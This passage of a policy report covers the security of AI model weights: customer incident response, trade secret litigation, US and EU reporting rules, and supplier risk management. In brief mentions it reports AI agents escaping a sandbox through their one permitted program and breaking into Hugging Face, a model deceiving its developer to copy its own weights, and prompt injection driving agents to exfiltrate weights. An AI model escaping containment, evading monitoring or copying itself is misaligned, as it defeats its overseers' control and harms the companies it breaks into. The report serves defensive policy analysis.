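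If only the shared model has leaked, the customer's most urgent task is to limit what its AI agents can do. The most dangerous agents are those that read emails from strangers and can also send money or run code. The customer can temporarily require a person to approve any payment or code before the agent proceeds. Agents that only summarise internal documents can probably continue as normal. Fraud checks that rely on the model need an independent backup.

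The customer should replace any passwords or keys the vendor held that the intruder may have reached. It should also preserve its own logs and search them for strange instructions in emails and documents, going back to the earliest possible date of the theft, because the public announcement may come months after the first attack.

Switching models on the first day is rarely wise, because an untested replacement can cause its own failures. Before switching, the customer should test the replacement on its own tasks and on the vendor's examples of known attacks. Meanwhile, it should record its costs, tell its insurer and send the formal notice its contract requires, since late notice can weaken a good claim.

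### What the law can recover

Damages can't recover stolen weights. A court can order a company to delete its copy, but the developer may never learn who else has one. The thief usually has no contract with the developer, so the developer needs another legal basis to sue.

In the United States, that basis is likely to be trade secret law. Mondaq's *Can You Keep (An AI) Secret?* explains that AI companies rely on it because the patent office publishes patents, which ends any secrecy, and because both patents and copyright have limits for material that AI generates. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights, which a program calculates during training. Many recent trade secret awards have exceeded $100 million. A developer can also ask for exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish), legal fees and court orders, as Apple has in a suit against OpenAI over hardware secrets,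 according to Mondaq's *Apple’s Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI’s Hardware Plans*. Apple hasn't yet proved its allegations.

The law protects a secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a woman who accused OpenAI of taking AI "frameworks" she developed with its public chatbot. A federal court dismissed her claim in January 2026, partly because she had shared her ideas with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and weights are very different from ideas typed into a chatbot. But a developer that sent weights to a partner without a confidentiality clause could face the same objection. The clauses on access, copies and deletion also help the developer prove that it took reasonable measures.

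It is hard to successfully sue a company that ends up with stolen material. xAI accused OpenAI of benefiting when an xAI engineer allegedly revealed training techniques in a recruiting presentation. According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, a judge dismissed the case in June 2026, holding that acquiring a secret requires active conduct, not just passively receiving it. OpenAI then asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million in legal fees. Under the judge's reasoning, a company that receives an unrequested link to stolen weights may not be liable. It would have a weaker defense if it downloaded or ran them, especially if it knew where they came from.

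The developer would then have to prove that the company used the weights. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that it is hard to show that a stolen file or method shaped another AI model, because even the people who build these models can't fully trace how they work. A thief who runs an exact copy is easier to catch. The same article describes *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, in which the court let a claim over stolen code proceed because the two companies' products had identical quirks and bugs. A watermark or fingerprint could serve as similar evidence for a model, but it would be much weaker against someone who had only used the stolen copy to train a new model.

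If someone posts the weights publicly, the developer may lose trade secret protection, and with it most claims against people who download them later.

Even a strong case can fail if the thief is abroad. US trade secret law can cover acts abroad if some step in the theft took place in the United States, but a foreign intelligence service won't obey an American judge, and a company without American assets has little to lose. Anthropic's share offering documents list state-sponsored hackers and insiders among those who might reach its models. An insider who stays in the country can go to prison, as can an executive who hires one. If the thief is out of reach, the developer can still sue the holder whose mistake let the thief in, and is much more likely to win if the contract named the control that the holder failed to maintain.

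## What laws and government buyers require

Contracts protect only the parties that sign them. A law could require every holder of a valuable model to secure it and require someone to warn customers after a theft. None of the main US and EU rules does both, and most address only the developer.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks for on weights | Reporting deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
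| Section 1513 of the US defence act for 2026 | Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under a Pentagon agreement | Security in proportion to the risk | Left to later rules | Law, but contractors' duties depend on new Pentagon rules |
| S. 5601, a US Senate bill | AI contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon deals | Reports on security and on who has access | 72 hours for acute national security risks | In committee |
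| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Security against outsiders and insiders | 5 days for stolen weights, under the Code | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large computing power | The largest must publish their security practices and follow them | 15 days, usually only if someone is hurt | In force |
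| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Practices from NIST and two other US agencies | Nobody | Restrict the ways a model's weights could be copied | None of its own | Voluntary guidance |

### The Pentagon as a customer

Section 1513 is the only one of these laws written to cover companies that host AI models as well as those that develop them. The U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence policy act, told the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI that the Pentagon buys and to make contractors follow it. The section lists model weights among the things to protect, and theft, tampering, insiders and suppliers among the risks. A cloud company that only runs another firm's model for the army would have its own duties, matched to the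 work it does.

The required protection rises with the damage that theft or tampering could do to national security. The highest level should be similar to the protection of national security systems, the computers that handle intelligence, military command and classified information. Few commercial hosts work to that standard outside their government business.

Two gaps could matter to a buyer. First, the definition excludes subcontractors that have no agreement with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would have to reach them through flow-down clauses. The law firm Freshfields, in *AI Supply Chain and Security*, expects the rules to extend deep into the supply chain anyway, whatever a company's size. Second, the statute is unclear on whether the Pentagon's requirements apply to copies of the same weights outside government. If a model runs on both a classified network and in a commercial data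 centre, a thief needs only the commercial copy.

Contractors have no duties under Section 1513 until the Pentagon changes its procurement rules, and Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that Congress set no deadline for this. The Pentagon had to send the congressional defence committees a status update by 16 June 2026, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so suppliers can't count on learning the timetable from it.

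Congress told the Pentagon to build the AI framework onto existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect certain kinds of sensitive government data. The Pentagon is now reconsidering CMMC, and in July 2026 it suspended the next phase, which would have brought in outside assessors that autumn. For now, contractors mostly assess themselves against an older NIST standard, SP 800-171, and government assessors check some of them, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

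The suspension probably changes little about how well anyone guards weights today, because a developer's commercial model usually isn't government data and CMMC wouldn't have covered it. The larger effect will probably be a delay in independent checks on AI contractors, because the AI framework was supposed to use CMMC's processes. CMMC itself grew out of the 2020 defence act and wasn't finalised until 2025.

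A company that lies in a self-assessment takes some legal risk. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment. Freshfields describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without properly complying, and it expects enforcement to extend to AI security terms.

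### A bill to make AI contractors report

While the framework is pending, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed reporting duties in S. 5601, introduced on 29 September 2026. The duties would apply to contractors that meet two tests (The Vanguard USA, 2026). They must have, or be seeking, at least $100 million in Pentagon contracts involving AI. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

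The second test covers companies that build on someone else's model. A consultancy with a $150 million contract could qualify without having trained a model itself, while a parts manufacturer with a $20 million contract wouldn't, even if it had a complete copy of the same model in its factory. The threshold spares small companies the paperwork, but it would also exempt some of the model holders with the weakest security.

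Contractors would report how they vet staff, control access, check suppliers and prevent the theft of weights. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) adds that they would have to disclose who has access to the weights and confirm at least every 90 days that their information is accurate and complete. They would have 72 hours to report a known or suspected national security incident, such as a theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability.

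The bill is still in the Senate Armed Services Committee. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. They could also try to attach it to the defence act for 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still circulating possible additions to that act at the end of November, though mostly about chip exports. The version of the act the House passed in July would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A milder June amendment on the House Rules Committee's website (2026) proposed voluntary guidance for AI contractors on insiders and espionage.

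### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The law presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets the law. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

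Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop, including outside groups and insiders. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, whereas the final version lets each developer set its own goal in light of what its models can do. The Code then lists specific measures:

- a register of every device and location where weights are stored
- encryption in storage and in transit
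- confidential computing while the model runs
- limits on what interfaces to the weights can output
- background checks on people with access
- independent security reviews

A developer can replace any of these with something else that achieves the same purpose.

The Code imposes no direct duties on hosts and on-premises customers unless they are also developers. But a developer can't keep a complete register of locations without its hosts' cooperation, so it has a good reason to write the Code's requirements into its contracts with them. A buyer can ask whether the developer has done so.

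The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment once anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense if the danger is a thief who wants a capable assistant, but less sense for the bank in the earlier example, because a thief may still want to steal its vendor's older model to attack the people who use it.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

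### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those that also have over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company.

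The act doesn't define "unreleased". It probably means weights that the developer hasn't made public, which would cover a closed model already on sale. A developer could argue for a narrower reading that covers only models it hasn't launched. A customer should ask its vendor which reading the framework uses, because the narrower one would exclude the launched models that almost everyone buys.

California's law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply by describing modest protections and maintaining them. Still, the state can enforce what would otherwise be a voluntary promise, because the law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about following their frameworks. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, which is small for a leading developer. The dispute over whether Anthropic's "insiders" included its cloud hosts' administrators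 would matter more if the same wording appeared in a framework under this law.

A developer may also redact parts of its framework to protect security or trade secrets. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. A customer can use that description to ask for the missing details in confidence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments align the act with California's and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to write and enforce rules. IRMI notes that private parties can't sue under the act, so a customer harmed by a violation would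 need another legal basis for a claim.

One remaining difference between the New York and California laws is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A developer covered by both could simplify compliance by using the 72-hour deadline for each.

### Thefts that injure nobody

In California, a developer usually doesn't have to report a theft of weights if nobody is hurt. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", and the first kind it lists is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury".

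A theft could still become reportable in other ways. The developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion in property damage from certain kinds of incident. It must also report when a model deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. So if a model deceived its developer and copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer might have to report it, even though it wouldn't have to report the same theft by an employee.

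The law's 24-hour deadline doesn't close this gap, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft that has hurt nobody isn't normally a critical safety incident.

New York's original text went further. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists unauthorised access to weights as an example of a potentially reportable event, because it suggested the model might cause critical harm. The amended law uses California's term "critical safety incident" and much of California's wording, so a theft without injuries is probably no longer reportable in New York either. Developers should check the final definition before January.

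The EU Code is stricter. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, and the Code expressly includes the exfiltration of weights, whether by a person or by the model itself. S. 5601 would also require Pentagon contractors to report a theft within 72 hours if it created an acute national security risk.

None of these rules requires the developer to tell its customers about a theft. Suppose the manufacturer's copy leaks and the developer finds out the next day. If the developer has signed the EU Code, it tells the European authorities within five days. In California, it may have nothing to report. Any report it does make goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish only anonymised yearly summaries. Unless its contract requires the developer to notify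 it, the bank may learn about the theft from a newspaper. Privacy law may require more if the thief took a version that a hospital had fine-tuned on patients' records.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents raises a similar problem. The agents broke into a real company, but nobody was physically hurt. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* judges that the laws in California, New York and Illinois are unlikely to force answers to the remaining questions.

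### Guidance on models that copy their own weights

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded to such incidents with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents with little human supervision, so it applies to outside evaluators as well as developers. Companies that deploy such agents may also find it useful.

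The guidance tells these organisations to find and restrict any route by which an agent could keep itself running or communicate without permission, especially channels for copying weights or running a model unmonitored. It also says that agents should reach only approved network addresses, through a monitored gateway, and that operators should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The last point is the most useful, because OpenAI's agents escaped through the one program they were allowed to use.

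It mostly doesn't cover theft by humans. The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If a criminal uses a prompt injection to make an agent copy the weights, the agencies treat the copying as instructed, and ordinary cybersecurity guidance applies.

Under the guidance, organisations should preserve whatever weights and checkpoints they need to investigate an incident, according to the National Law Review. This could conflict with a contract that requires an evaluator to delete its copies within seven days. The contract should make an exception for evidence, but the evaluator should add the preserved copy to its register and protect it like any other copy, because it could also leak.

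The guidance also calls for notifying everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target. This would include companies like the Modal customer whose application OpenAI's agents took over on their way to Hugging Face. Under the guidance, developers, evaluators and infrastructure companies should also share lessons. According to the National Law Review article, the practices are expected to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some legal force even though they are voluntary.

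The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a separate section of the defence act that orders the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance is closer to what a holder of weights needs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the more than 400 participants in a NIST workshop in May saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

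### Should governments make security mandatory?

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with exceptions for companies from close allies. Four months later, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. US export policy has since concentrated on chips. Lau and colleagues describe a November 2026 rule aimed at Chinese developers that rent restricted chips through overseas data centres.

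The economic argument for mandatory controls is that a developer bears only part of the loss from a theft. It has good reason to guard its most valuable asset, but it doesn't pay for the damage when someone uses the stolen model to defraud a bank or attack a hospital. It may therefore spend less on security than is best for society, even if the amount makes sense for its shareholders. A host or an on-premises customer has a weaker incentive because it doesn't own the model and its contract may cap its liability.

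Buyers can't easily correct this, because a company with poor security can look as safe as one with excellent security until someone discovers a theft. California's legislature found that some developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and insufficient. However, Anthropic introduced egress limits before any of these state laws took effect, so the market produces some security by itself.

The main objections are cost and the effect on small suppliers, and CMMC is a warning about both. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the programme was hitting small and medium-sized companies "inappropriately hard". More than half of the 1,100 or so responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, which isn't surprising, since many came from contractors who would have had to pay. The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors follow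 the rules. They earn money from the programme, but their question still needs an answer.

This objection is weaker for weights than for the data CMMC protects. Thousands of small companies handle some sensitive defence data, but few need a readable copy of a frontier model. A rule limited to holders of valuable weights would exempt nearly all of them, and the rest could use a hosted service instead.

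A good standard is also hard to write into law. Even RAND's experts couldn't agree on what would stop the most capable states from stealing model weights. Hochul complained that New York's original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", but a very specific law may keep companies paying for controls that no longer work. Davies argues that a certificate shows only how secure a company was on the day of the assessment. That supports testing security continuously rather than relying on self-assessment, which has the same weakness and is less independent.

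Mandates could delay the use of AI, and Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh that delay against the security benefit. A new partner could wait up to a year for its first model, since RAND's SL3 controls can take that long to introduce, and by then the model might be no better than a free one. The partner would have to introduce the controls only once, so the next model could arrive without the wait.

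Mandatory reporting is much easier to defend than mandatory controls. It costs little when nothing has gone wrong, doesn't depend on agreement about the best defences, and would produce the evidence about thefts that everyone lacks. California could remove the injury condition for stolen weights and require notice to customers as well as the state. But governments would have to guard the reports carefully. S. 5601 would require a list of everyone who can access the weights at each large Pentagon contractor, and that list would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service looking for someone to bribe.

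Binding security rules make the most sense for the few models whose theft could seriously harm outsiders, and they should cover every holder of a readable copy, including hosts. Section 1513 as written comes closest to this, but it covers only AI that the Pentagon buys. A broader federal law is possible in the new Congress. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Lau and colleagues say would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state AI laws. It could give developers a common minimum standard, though companies would still face different deadlines in different places.

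## Running the controls as part of supply chain risk management

Current laws mostly leave customers to judge their own suppliers. Many organisations already do this through supply chain risk management, in which they find, rank and reduce the risks that suppliers bring. The same process works for protecting model weights, but an organisation has to rank its suppliers differently and ask for evidence that a general security certificate may not provide.

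### NIST's guidance

NIST's *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (2022), also known as SP 800-161, is the most detailed official guide. One of its examples of supply chain risk is a store chain that suffers a massive data breach because an air-conditioning vendor had access to the chain's data-sharing portal. A list of only technology suppliers would have omitted that vendor.

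SP 800-161 describes a cycle in which an organisation decides how much risk it will accept, assesses its suppliers, responds to what it finds, and monitors for changes. NIST acknowledges that buyers often can't see how a supplier develops or delivers what they buy. It expects each organisation to adapt the guidance to its own size and resources.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 is much shorter and lists results rather than methods. Its supply chain category has ten outcomes, according to NIST. Three of them set up the programme by establishing a strategy, assigning roles and connecting the work to the organisation's other risk management. The other seven follow a supplier from selection to departure:

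- know the suppliers and rank them by criticality
- put security requirements into contracts
- investigate suppliers before signing
- track and respond to their risks during the relationship
- include them in incident planning
- monitor how well the security practices work
- plan for what happens after the contract ends

NIST wrote both documents for technology in general, so a buyer has to work out what each step means for weights. For a developer, the suppliers that matter most are the holders and anyone who can log in to their systems. For a customer such as the bank in the earlier example, the suppliers that matter most are its AI vendors and the holders those vendors rely on.

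### Listing and ranking suppliers

The bank's list should start with its own systems. For each system that uses a model, the bank needs to know the model's version and who sold, trained and runs it. One customer service chatbot may involve a reseller, an inference platform, a cloud host and a developer. The Coalition for Secure AI divides the AI supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and the bank can use these categories as a checklist to find suppliers it has missed. A vendor may refuse to name every holder of the weights, but it can usually disclose how many there are, what kind of company each is, and what security standard they must meet.

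In a quick-start guide to the framework, NIST (2024) suggests ranking suppliers by the importance of what they supply, the sensitivity of the data they handle and their degree of access to the organisation's systems. For weights, a simple version is to rank suppliers by what they can reach and how much harm their failure would do. Ranking them by how much they charge would be a mistake, because a small maintenance company whose technicians have administrator logins can be a much bigger risk than a reseller that receives millions of dollars a year.

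| | Cloud host | Evaluator working on the developer's machines | Chatbot reseller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it can reach | A complete copy, perhaps readable by its administrators | The model's internals, through temporary accounts | The model's answers, and its own customers' prompts |
| What its failure could cost | Permanent loss of the weights, or a long outage | Theft through a stolen account | Leaked conversations and misuse of access keys |
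| Rank for weight theft | High | High until its accounts close | Low |
| Evidence to ask for | An attack test and an audit that both cover the weights | A security assessment before the work, and session logs during it | A questionnaire |
| When to check again | Every year and after major changes | At the start and end of each project | When the contract comes up for renewal |

The reseller ranks low for weight theft, but the bank may still rank it high for privacy because it handles customers' conversations. Keeping the rankings separate is better than averaging them, since a combined score could hide a serious weakness.

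Rankings also go out of date. NIST advises organisations to redo an assessment if a supplier starts handling more sensitive data than the assessment covered. The same should apply when a reseller starts hosting the model itself, or when an evaluator that has worked remotely asks for a copy.

The ranking determines which of the minimum controls described earlier each supplier must maintain. Requiring SL3 of a reseller that only passes on queries would raise its prices without protecting any weights.

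### How the risks add up

Even if every holder looks acceptable on its own, a developer may have too many of them. Suppose four holders have yearly chances of 1, 1, 2 and 5 percent of losing the weights. These numbers are invented. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 8.8%

The developer could reduce this in several ways:

| Change | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
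| --- | --- |
| No change | 8.8% |
| One of the 1% holders becomes perfectly secure | 7.8% |
| The weakest holder improves from 5% to 1% | 4.9% |
| The weakest holder gives up its copy | 4.0% |

The weakest holder is responsible for more than half of the risk. Helping it improve reduces the risk nearly as much as removing it would, while perfecting an already strong holder reduces it very little. The risk also builds up over time, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one theft within three years is about 24 percent.

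The thefts are unlikely to be independent. Holders often run the same software, and one maintenance company may have logins at several of them. Suppose the developer based its four estimates on each holder's own controls and overlooked a 3 percent yearly chance that someone exploits a flaw in software they all use. The total then rises to 11.5 percent, and it is still 6.8 percent after the weakest holder gives up its copy. Removing the shared risk requires fixing or replacing that software.

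If the estimates already include the shared flaw, the formula instead overstates the chance of at least one theft. For example, if the flaw accounts for 1 percentage point of each holder's risk, that chance is about 6 percent rather than 8.8, because thefts would tend to happen together. This clustering matters most when the holders have different things to lose, such as their own fine-tuned versions, since one stolen copy is enough to expose a model they all share.

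Nobody has good data on how often holders lose weights, so the sum can't predict a theft, but it is useful for comparing options. The weakest holder is the best place to start whether its true figure is 3 percent or 10 percent.

### What certificates and tests can prove

NIST accepts several ways of checking a supplier, including certificates, site visits, outside assessments and the supplier's own statements. It recommends more rigorous checks for more critical suppliers. AI developers draw on many standards. The security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to standards including SOC 2, ISO 42001 and NIST's SP 800-53, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025).

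A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers their design on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. The company writes the description of the system being audited, so a report on its public service may leave out the research machines that hold the same weights. The report may also exclude the cloud host, in which case the auditors don't test the host's controls.

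ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a similar one for managing AI. An ISO 27001 certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter checks each year. ISO 42001 deals mainly with how a company governs its AI, for example by assessing the AI's effects on people, so a company could meet it and still protect its model weights badly.

| Evidence | What it can show about weights | What it can miss | What to ask |
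| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Access limits and logging worked for several months | Machines and hosts outside the description | Does it cover every system that stores or runs the weights? |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a process for finding and treating security risks | Whether its controls would stop a capable thief | What is the certificate's scope, and which controls did the company leave out? |
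| ISO 42001 certificate | The company has a process for managing AI risks | Most of what protects weights from theft | Which other evidence covers security? |
| Questionnaire | What the supplier will state in writing | Problems it hides or doesn't know about | How many copies exist, and how many people can read them? |
| Outside attack test | Whether skilled testers could reach the weights | Routes outside the test, and later changes | Did the testers try to copy the weights, and what did they achieve? |
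| Attestation records | Approved software was running when it received the key | Physical attacks such as TEE.fail, and copies elsewhere | Which software versions does the developer approve, and who checks the machines? |

A test attack on the weights is probably the most informative evidence about a cloud host, because it tests the controls together. A failed attack proves less than a successful one, since the testers may have had only two weeks and an intelligence service can take years. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is a good complement because it covers routine work that testers rarely see, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. Questionnaires are weak evidence, but precise questions make them more useful. A supplier can answer "yes" to "Do you protect model weights?" without checking anything, but it has to investigate to say how many copies of the weights it has.

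*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits designed specifically for leading AI developers. These would cover model theft and look at the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The paper defines four levels of assurance. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more confidential information. AAL-4 would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

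For now, even a good audit can't rule out that a developer is hiding a copy or an incident. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, so they may be inclined to favour more auditing. But the paper also warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise, and that a company that pays its auditor may influence the result.

Brundage and colleagues also point out that some findings can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change often. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. A buyer can do this without waiting for new institutions. For example, it can treat a test of a host's servers as valid for one year or until the host replaces the software that runs the model, whichever comes first.

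### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, including CISA in the United States, published guidance on what such a list should contain for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) sorts the entries into seven groups, which cover the list itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

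The entries for a model include its name, version, producer and licence, and any earlier model it is based on. They also include a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, so an on-premises customer can check that it received the right version.

These lists would be most useful on the day a vendor announces a theft. The bank could search them for the stolen version and might find it in a document tool from a different supplier. The record of earlier models also helps, because attacks developed on a stolen model can work on its fine-tuned versions.

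But the lists have no entry for the companies that store copies of the weights. The infrastructure entries cover software and hardware, and the security entries cover controls and certificates. The hash can't reveal a theft, because an exact stolen copy has the same hash as the original.

It would probably be a mistake for the G7 to add an entry for holders, because suppliers share bills of materials with many customers and their software tools, and the names could easily reach a thief. The confidential register of copies is a better place for them. The developer can give customers a summary and let an auditor check it against the full register.

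The AI guidance is voluntary, although Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that it could help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) counts 48 entries and argues that a list nobody has to complete can't serve as a minimum. It also finds some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended to fill in consistently. Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' ancestry as trade secrets, so the lists will often have gaps for the most widely used models.

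CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with partners in July, sensibly addresses such gaps by saying that a list's author should state whether a missing item is unknown or withheld. A buyer may treat the list as incomplete if essential details are withheld. The document covers all software, including AI, but adds no AI-specific entries. It also explains that a digital signature doesn't show that a list is complete.

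Friedman and Leiserson suggest requiring suppliers to track their components and answer specific questions about them until there is a shared standard. This approach suits weights well because a buyer can ask "Which companies run this model for you?" even though no standard list contains the answer. But the buyer has to trust the supplier's records, so the contract should make a false answer a breach.

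### Relying on a few hosts

NIST suggests that buyers look at how concentrated a market is, because this can reveal hidden dependencies. The three cloud companies that host Claude, for example, also rent computing power to many other companies. A bank that buys models from two developers may find that both models run in the same host's data centres. A serious break-in there could expose both models, and the host might have to suspend both services while it investigates.

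Spreading a model across more hosts makes an outage less harmful but a theft more likely. In the earlier example, the three safer holders had a combined risk of 4.0 percent. Adding a backup host with a 1 percent risk would raise it to 4.9 percent. The developer can get most of the benefit by storing an encrypted copy at the backup host and releasing the key only when that host has to run the model.

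A customer can prepare by choosing a fallback model from a different developer and a different host. An unrelated model is also less likely to have the same weaknesses, although some attacks work on models from different developers. An open model is a reasonable choice because nobody can withdraw a copy the customer already has. However, attackers can study it as freely as a stolen one, so the customer should give it fewer permissions, for instance by letting it draft payments but not send them.

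To keep the fallback ready, the bank could send it a small share of its routine work each month and compare the results. It should also keep its prompts, test cases and fine-tuning data in a form that other models can use. This costs money every month even if no theft ever happens, but the fallback also helps if the main vendor raises its prices or has an outage.

### Monitoring suppliers and ending relationships

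Yearly reviews miss changes that happen between them. NIST tells buyers to watch for changes in a supplier's structure or operations, product updates and political developments. It also recommends contracts that let the buyer leave if a new risk can't be reduced to an acceptable level. For example, if a competitor of the developer buys a manufacturer that holds a copy of the weights, the manufacturer's controls may not change, but its new owner has a reason to want the weights. The developer should review the relationship before the sale closes and stop releasing decryption keys if it isn't satisfied.

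Suppliers should also take part in incident planning. In one simple exercise, the developer calls a host's emergency number on a Sunday night, reports a fictional theft, and measures how long the host takes to find someone who can block outgoing connections. OpenAI's agents moved through Hugging Face's clusters over a weekend, so a test during office hours could be misleading.

An exit is much easier to plan early than during a dispute. Cloudaware's *GV.SC-10* reproduces NIST's examples, which include planning for both normal and adverse endings, checking that a supplier's access is closed, and ensuring it returns or safely disposes of the organisation's data. Bankruptcy is a good test of the plan for weights, because the staff who know where the copies are may leave and the servers may be sold. A developer that controls the decryption keys can withdraw them without the holder's help.

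The developer should keep former holders of the weights in its records. A holder's employee could copy the weights during the contract and post them two years later. The developer could then trace the leak only if it had kept its watermark records.

### Lessons from nuclear plants, chemical sites and hospitals

In other industries too, a company's weak security can harm outsiders. Mitch and colleagues studied US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the electricity grid, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed experts from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They identified four elements that an effective system needs, and found more security gaps where one of them was weak. A buyer can apply the same elements to its own suppliers.

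| Element | What it involves | What it implies for AI suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leadership and institutional capacity | An organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run the system | The buyer names one person who can refuse a supplier, and gives them technical help |
| Security requirements | Clear expectations for protecting data, systems and buildings | The contract names a standard and the systems that hold the weights |
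| Compliance verification | Audits, inspections and reports | Someone independent checks those systems |
| Enforcement | Penalties, or the loss of a benefit | The supplier loses money, customers or its copy if it fails |

The federal chemical security programme shows why the first element matters. Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, and the government could then no longer enforce its standards at chemical sites. A company's supplier programme can fail in a similar way if the person in charge leaves and nobody takes over.

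AI suppliers now have fairly good requirements, including RAND's 262 controls for SL3, but verification and enforcement are much weaker. Few outsiders can inspect a leading developer, and a customer that depends on one model can't easily threaten to leave. Independent tests of existing standards would therefore help buyers more than another standard would.

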